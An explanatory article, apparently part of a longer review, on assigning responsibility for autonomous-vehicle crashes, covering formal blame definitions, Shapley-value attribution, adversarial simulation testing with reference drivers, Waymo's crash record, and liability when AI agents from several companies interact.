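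Making a single party responsible doesn't always reduce harm. In another example, three cars collide only if all three make the same choice. If they choose in the order A, B, C, then B and C can each prevent the crash, and both are responsible if it happens. Naumov counts such shared responsibility as a defect because each party can blame the other. He removes it by hiding A's choice from B, which leaves only C responsible.

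But hiding the choice also removes a safeguard. Suppose a car that can prevent the crash fails to do so one time in 100. When B can see A's choice, a crash requires two failures, which happens once in 10,000 times. When B can't see it and A and B choose at random, they match half the time, and a crash then requires only C's failure. The version with clearer blame therefore has a crash once in 200 times, which is 50 times as often.

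### Sharing out responsibility after a crash

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, start from a record of a crash and work out how much each party contributed to it. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick a moment in the record and a subset of the parties.
2. Let the parties in the subset switch to the actions that make a crash least likely, while the others do what they really did.
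3. From the next moment on, let everybody act as safely as possible, and calculate the probability of a crash.
4. Repeat this for every subset and every moment. Then divide the result among the parties by average contribution, using the Shapley value.

Each party's share is its degree of responsibility. Applying the method to Naumov's examples, with a single moment of choice, shows how it differs from his definitions:

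| Crash | Responsible under Naumov's definitions | Shares under the method of Niu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two cars: A keeps its speed, B slows | Both | Half each |
| Two lorries: both slow | B | All to B |
| Two lorries: A keeps its speed, B slows | Both | Half each |
| Two cars equally far away: both keep their speed | Nobody | Half each |

The last row differs because Naumov asks whether a car could have been sure of avoiding the crash, while Niu and colleagues ask whether a different choice would have avoided it, given what the other car did. Either car could have prevented the crash by slowing down, but neither could have known that at the time. Niu and colleagues' method therefore leaves no gap here, but it blames the cars for guessing wrong.

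The number of subsets doubles with each extra party, from 16 for four cars to more than a million for 20, so Niu and colleagues add shortcuts that first narrow down who might be responsible. They tested the method on simulated versions of three crashes from US government records. The third step is optimistic, because it can count an action as preventing a crash even if everyone would have had to drive perfectly afterwards to avoid it. The method also compares each driver's action with the safest possible one, without checking whether a competent driver could have managed it.

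### Testing with hostile opponents

Testers can also cause crashes on purpose by putting a hostile driver near the car in a simulator. Any crash that happens while the proof's assumptions hold is a valid counterexample to a one-sided guarantee. When checking a no-fault guarantee, testers have to discard the crashes that nobody could have avoided.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds this filter into a system called CARS. The system picks the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest threat to the tested car, and switches to another if the threat changes. A model trained on recorded traffic then controls that vehicle, with rewards for closing in on the tested car and hitting it.

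After a crash, CARS (Xiao et al.) replays the scene with the opponent on the same path and a reference driver in place of the tested car. The reference driver keeps to the car's recorded route and controls only its speed. If the reference driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes the crash to the tested car. The idea comes from UN Regulation 157, which compares automated systems with a careful and competent human driver. The main reference driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model from that regulation, which brakes harder as the danger grows. The other two are a Japanese model of a careful driver and RSS.

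The table gives the share of generated crashes that each reference driver would have avoided. STRIVE and SafeSim are earlier systems that generate crashes.

| Source of the crashes | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
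| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

A count of crashes from STRIVE would give almost no information about the tested car, since even a careful driver would have been in more than nine out of ten of them. The CARS figures are shares of the crashes that CARS produced, not crash rates. The tested car also ran research software, not a commercial system.

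The verdict also depends on which reference driver the tester picks. On city streets, all three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes and none would have avoided 2.2%, so in the remaining 24% that choice determines whether the tested car is at fault. A regulator has to choose the reference driver before the test, or the developer can choose a lenient one afterwards. If a developer says that its car follows RSS, the RSS column tests that claim directly, because a crash that the RSS driver would have avoided with the same parameter values suggests that the car isn't following RSS.

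Because the reference drivers can only brake, a crash that a driver could have avoided only by steering counts as unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues think this partly explains the lower figures for roundabouts. Their tests use one opponent at a time and include no pedestrians or cyclists. The opponents also hardly ever accelerate or brake at more than 7 m/s², so the tests don't show what happens when the car in front brakes harder than the 8 m/s² that earlier examples assumed.

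### The record on real roads

Road data measure harm directly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that using them to validate a car's decisions would take about 30 billion miles of driving after every change to the planning software. They also rejected two substitutes, simulation and counting how often a safety driver has to step in. A simulator that predicts crashes well for one version of the software may fail for the next, because the new version might confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model. The number of interventions depends on how easy the test roads are.

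Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace, 30 billion miles would take 150 years. Common harms need far fewer miles, however. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas:

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
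| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The improvement varies with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total. A car that drives well should show this pattern, because it controls its distance to the car ahead but not the distance the driver behind keeps.

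*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body backed by US car insurers, provides similar evidence from official crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

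Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, or 84%. The 64 include all the crashes that a person would have reported, and only two are known to have caused serious injury. The 84% alone does not measure safety, since Koopman's blameless robotaxi would score 100% with twice as many crashes as a human driver. The rates are more informative. Per million miles, Waymo had about 1.1 crashes in which it was not the main contributor, while human drivers had about 4.1 crashes of all kinds. If human drivers are not the main contributor in roughly half of theirs, they have about two such crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars would then be avoiding many of the crashes that others would have caused, which is the skill Koopman fears a no-fault standard would neglect.

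The benefit may be smaller than it appears. In nearly half of the 64 crashes the Waymo was empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports criticism that they also include old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. No other company publishes enough mileage data for a similar comparison.

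Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. When the total was about 100 million miles, Koopman divided each death equally among the vehicles involved, which gave Waymo 0.47 deaths from two crashes. He compared this with 0.63 for human drivers and called the two roughly similar. But 0.63 is the probability of at least one fatal crash over that distance, and the expected number is about one. The gap is therefore wider than he suggests, though two crashes are too few for a firm conclusion.

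None of this tests a proof, because the record combines years of software versions and doesn't show whether the cars followed RSS or any other set of rules. Waymo says that its crash data don't establish whether a car is safe enough, and that it decides this separately before releasing each software version.

### Liability when several AI agents interact

Cars leave physical evidence and recordings, but when AI agents from several companies carry out a task together, there may be no record of who did what. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes an agent from company X that passes part of a task to an agent from company Y, which calls on an agent from company Z. No person chose that combination, and harm can come from the way the agents interact even if none of them malfunctions.

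California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that it doesn't say how to divide liability among three companies. She thinks that existing doctrines fit badly too:

- Product liability for components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas here an agent picks them while it works.
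- An employer's liability for its agents depends on identifying who authorised the action, and a chain of handovers between companies can make that impossible.
- Joint liability requires evidence of what each party contributed, and most such systems don't log what passes between agents.

Even if one agent clearly caused the harm, the victim may be unable to show which one. Niu and colleagues' method couldn't help, because it needs a record of every party's actions.

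Srinivasan proposes three remedies. Every handover should leave a log of which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Every agent should have a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. Legislators should say who pays, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility unless it can show otherwise.

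That presumption would give victims somebody to sue, but it would assign responsibility differently from Naumov's ordering. At his junction, the responsible car chooses last and knows what the other has done, whereas a coordinating agent chooses first and its developer would have to answer for what other companies' agents do afterwards. The developer could limit that risk by having its agent work only with agents that keep logs.
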